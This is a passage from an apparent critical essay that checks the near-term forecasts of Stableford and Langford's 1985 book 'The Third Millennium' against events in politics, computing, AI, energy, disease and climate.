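Other critics had little to say about the book when Stableford died. James praised the Emortality novels and *Sexual Chemistry* but did not mention the history behind them. In his obituary for the online magazine Black Gate, *Brian Stableford, July 25, 1948* (2024), Horton called the novels "major work" but described *The Third Millennium* only as "an intriguing piece of futuristic speculation". That description fits the authors' defence of the book as speculation, not prediction. None of the obituarists asked whether any of it had come true.

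## The near-term forecasts compared with events

No named critic seems to have gone back to *The Third Millennium* to check its forecasts. Langford came closest in Ansible's *Looking Forward*, a column he wrote after Terry Pratchett was knighted in 2009. In it he collects lucky guesses from old science fiction, such as Jules Verne's choice of Florida as the launch site for a moon shot. He ends with his own failed predictions of knighthoods for Brian Aldiss and Iain Banks, but doesn't mention the 1985 book.

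The fullest retrospective is an anonymous one on encyclopedia.lol. Its writer bought a copy some thirty years after first seeing the book and decided it did not hold up to adult scrutiny. He called 1985 "a profoundly bad year to make predictions about the future". Most of his complaints are sound, but they are one reader's opinion, and at least one of the complaints is mistaken.

Each forecast is rated right, partly right, wrong or not yet due. "Not yet due" covers anything dated after 2026, and anything that Langford or the reviewers mention without a date, unless it has already happened. This favours the book, because an undated forecast that hasn't come true is hardly ever rated wrong.

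Adding up the verdicts on *The Third Millennium* would be misleading, because they cover only the events that Langford and a few readers happened to mention, and they chose the funny, alarming and absurd ones. *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, could be scored as a whole because it contains a list of 100 technical predictions. According to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, a researcher named Albright had eight experts rate every item in 2002, on a scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?"

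### The bomb over Sabha

The book's most precise early forecast, which Langford joked about having to make excuses for, was wrong. According to Kirkus, the book has Israel exploding a small nuclear device above the Libyan city of Sabha in 2011, but this did not happen.

In Libya that year, a revolt against Muammar Gaddafi became a civil war, and NATO and its partners bombed his forces from March to October. A generous reader might give the book some credit for predicting foreign air strikes on the right country in the right year, but the attackers, the weapons and the war were all different. Libya was also an easy guess in 1985, and American aircraft bombed Tripoli only five months after Langford's speech. In the SF Encyclopedia entry *Prediction*, Peter Nicholls and Langford warn that many of science fiction's supposed hits are "correct only if facts are stretched a little".

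The weaker claim, that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in war by now, is also wrong. No country has done so since August 1945. But Kirkus says the strike on Sabha is the first since Nagasaki, so in the book nobody uses a nuclear weapon between 1985 and 2011. That forecast was right, and many people in 1985 would have doubted it. It deserves only limited credit, because a history that had to reach the year 3000 could hardly start with a nuclear war in the 1990s.

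The absence of a nuclear attack is also weaker evidence than it might seem against the general view Stableford gave Morgan, that near-future wars with atomic weapons were highly likely. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1985, the chance of reaching 2026 without it would be about 66 per cent (0.99 to the power of 41). At 2 per cent a year it would be about 44 per cent, and at 5 per cent about 12 per cent. Four decades without nuclear use are therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent but weak evidence against 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent a year, nuclear use before 2100 would be more likely than not. Stableford gave neither a yearly figure nor a final date, so his view cannot yet be judged right or wrong.

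### Politics

The clearest political error is the survival of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia.lol reader says that it and the United States both last for hundreds of years. Another anonymous reader, in the SFF Chronicles forum discussion *Speculating about the next fifty years*, remembers the Soviet Union "hanging on into the 2900's". They may be remembering the same passages differently, but the forecast is wrong on either account because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, six years after the book came out and before the first year it covers.

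The encyclopedia.lol reader counts the forecast that the United States will survive for centuries as part of the same "biggest miss". That is premature, since the United States still exists and those centuries have not happened yet.

Many science-fiction writers also wrongly expected the Soviet Union to last. Reactor's article on Cold War fiction, *Five SF Works That Predicted a Very Different End*, describes a story in which the victorious Soviets let Americans carry on with capitalism, believing it will distract them from politics. However, the blogger frustratedpilot looked through the 1981 *Book of Predictions* in 2002 and found that more than one of its experts had forecast the fall of the Soviet Union, one of them to within a year. So people were discussing the possibility before Stableford and Langford started work. This doesn't mean the collapse was easy to foresee, because a book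 with many predictions from many experts will contain some good ones by luck.

In The Third Millennium, the arms race winds down in the 22nd century because of prudence and a shortage of money. Much the same causes helped to end the Soviet-American arms race within a few years of the book's publication, more than a century earlier than it forecast. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although China has been building more.

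The forecast of a powerful United Nations is also not yet due, since the Los Angeles Times placed it in "the centuries immediately ahead". So far events have gone the other way. The organisation still depends on contributions from its members, some of whom pay late, and the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against themselves. The book's rents on high-seas farming do have a faint counterpart. The Law of the Sea convention of 1982 provides for payments from mining on the deep seabed, and Stableford may have got the idea from the news. A newer treaty on life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, provides for sharing the profits from marine genetic resources. Neither treaty gives the United Nations much money of its own.

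The forecast that corporations will outgrow the United Nations is set later still, so it is not yet due either. Stableford's looser version from 2001, in which governments lose relevance as big companies acquire the real power, is partly right. A few technology companies now run networks that governments and armies depend on. But in the spring of 2020 governments closed shops, schools and borders across most of the world within weeks, which no company could have done.

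The book's most accurate political forecast is a joke in which, according to Langford, Birmingham goes bankrupt after investing in a magnetic-levitation underground railway. The joke was topical in 1985, because Birmingham Airport had opened a short magnetic-levitation shuttle the year before. In September 2023 Birmingham City Council announced that it could not balance its budget, which is as close as an English council can come to bankruptcy. The main causes were equal-pay claims and a new computer system that went far over budget. The forecast is partly right, since the city ran out of money but did not build the railway.

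### Computing and artificial intelligence

The encyclopedia.lol reader complained that the book makes "very little" of the future of computing and digital networks, although biotechnology and biological warfare play a large part in its near future. The complaint is mostly fair, but the book includes some computing.

Langford quoted a headline from an electronic edition of *The Times*. That forecast is right, since *The Times* has been online since 1996, but it was only a short step from the teletext news already available on British televisions. Foster noticed computerised infantrymen, a forecast that is partly right because armies now use armed drones and some ground robots, though human soldiers still do most of the infantry's work. The caption about bubble memory looks very dated because manufacturers soon gave up the technology, but the packager wrote it.

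The book also predicts a self-driving car, the "Tiger-Dream Machine", made by Ford's fictional successor, Ford Autocar. This is partly right, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver. In 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed.

None of this amounts to a forecast of the internet. Nobody who has described the book mentions ordinary people using networks to publish, shop, work or find each other. None of the verdicts quite fits this omission, because it isn't a false forecast. It is still a serious fault in a book presented as a history, because historians in the year 3000 would surely discuss how most of humanity came to be connected in the early 21st century.

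Stableford and Langford could have foreseen this, because others already had. Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave*, published in 1980, argued that information technology was transforming society, and SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* says that no other vision of a transformed society reached a wider audience. Frederik Pohl had gone further in fiction. In *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialised from 1965, everybody carries a "joymaker" that combines a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library and secretary. The *Book of Predictions* included e-mail. The *Prediction* entry that Langford signed says that science fiction was slow to notice computers and caught up only when they were becoming commonplace. By 1985 they were common enough for Langford to joke about 38.61 home computers per Briton within three years. The deadline was absurd, but the figure may seem less so to anyone who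 now counts the processors in a family's phones, car and kitchen.

The cuts may have made matters worse. Some of the missing explanations could have been about computers, but Stableford never said so.

The encyclopedia.lol reader found the section on artificial intelligence silly. In the book, engineers build several "talking head" AIs, and the law accepts one as a person only when somebody gives it a full body. The talking heads were a good guess. By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, mostly through conversational programs that have no body, and the best of them can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The law does not treat these programs as persons, but that half of the forecast is not yet due.

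The idea that a body would make the difference is less silly than the reader thought. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with a lifelike face and limited conversational ability. This was a publicity stunt, but far more capable programs without faces have not been offered citizenship. Stableford and Langford may have been right that people judge whether a machine is a person partly by its looks.

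### Transport and energy

Langford called the book's mention of the Channel Tunnel "fortuitous". The tunnel opened in May 1994, so the book was right that it would open. If the book places the opening within the thousand years it covers, its date is at least six years too late. The forecast was fairly safe, because the British and French governments were already inviting proposals for a fixed link in 1985.

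The book correctly forecast the spread of electric cars. In 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. The Los Angeles Times reviewer already found the idea familiar in 1985, so Stableford and Langford deserve little credit for originality. The book also forecast helium airships and holographic video, but for dates that have not yet arrived. A few companies are building airships, but hardly anyone travels in one. Television viewers tried ordinary 3D sets around 2010 and soon lost interest.

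The forecast of fusion power is not yet due. The reviewers don't say when the worldwide grid arrives, but the caption that Langford dictated about anti-nuclear propaganda implies that reactors are running by 2091. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced about 3.15 megajoules from a fusion reaction after its lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target. This was a milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the mains. No power station runs on fusion, and electricity is far from free.

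The book's forecast of the decades before fusion has held up less well than its forecast of fusion itself. Some oil has become harder to extract, as the book expected, but fracking has made the United States the world's largest producer, and global output is close to its highest ever. Solar power has also grown enormously, and in 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. The Guardian, which had objected that the book slighted solar power, turned out to be closer to the truth on that point. The long energy austerity the book predicted could still come later in the century, but cheap solar panels have made it much less likely that the world will have to wait for fusion to have plentiful energy.

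### Food, plagues and rising seas

Langford thought genetic engineering would obviously be big business, and he was right. Companies use it to make insulin, vaccines, crops and cancer treatments. The Los Angeles Times dated the book's grass chop to 2100. If the chop was meant to replace meat, its equivalent arrived most of a century early, since shoppers can already buy burgers made from plants.

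The three engineered plagues are harder to judge. Covid-19 killed millions of people from 2020 onwards, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. Nobody has shown that anyone designed it as a weapon, so it does not confirm the book's plague wars, which are set at a date still in the future. But Covid-19 alone killed more than a million Americans, which casts doubt on the book's account of American medicine easily coping with three pathogens at once.

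Even so, the book took infectious disease more seriously than some earlier forecasters had. EUISS, the European Union's security think tank, notes in *What we got wrong*, its review of old predictions, that *Time* magazine predicted in 1966 that all viral and bacterial diseases would be wiped out by 2000. By the time Stableford and Langford were writing, AIDS had made such confidence hard to maintain.

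The Third Millennium covers climate change, and the subject was not hard to find in 1985. Langford's speech that year mentioned the runaway greenhouse effect, and both Kirkus and the Los Angeles Times mentioned the rising water. The encyclopedia.lol reader was therefore mistaken when he wrote that, weirdly, the book says little about any kind of climate change. He may have meant that it spends few pages on the subject, or that it treats energy mainly as a problem of supply.

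The forecast is partly right. The Earth was about 1.5°C warmer in 2024 than before industrialisation, glaciers and ice sheets are shrinking, and the sea has risen by more than 20 centimetres since 1900. "Runaway" is too strong, because scientists use the word for warming that keeps going by itself, and the present warming still depends mostly on what people burn. The flooding of London would take several metres of water and is not yet due. Langford had called the greenhouse effect a safe option, and it was safe in that scientists had been warning about it for years.

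### Technology against politics

These results seem at first to support the Los Angeles Times's view that Stableford and Langford understood technology better than politics. Their clearest failures were the forecasts that the Soviet Union would survive and that a bomb would explode over Sabha, while electric cars, genetic engineering and the electronic newspaper all arrived. The *Prediction* entry says that science fiction as a whole has generally done slightly better at forecasting politics and society than technology.

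But many people in 1985 already expected most of the technical developments that the book got right. It largely omits computer networks and cheap solar power, which have changed the world more than electric cars have. The gap in computing may be due to the division of labour that Ansible describes, under which computing was nobody's speciality, although it should have been part of Langford's half. The division of labour is harder to blame for the error about the Soviet Union, since Stableford was responsible for politics and taught sociology.

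The Los Angeles Times reviewer objected to windowless houses and starlings but missed the book's problems with the Soviet Union and computers, so even a hostile critic in 1985 could share some of its blind spots. The reviewer's main complaint, however, was about causes, and there the events of the last forty years have supported the review more than the book. Solar panels became cheap partly because German governments subsidised them and Chinese manufacturers built them on a huge scale. Subsidies and pollution rules did a great deal for electric cars. Birmingham, which in the book ruins itself with an ambitious railway, got into financial trouble largely because it had paid women less than men.
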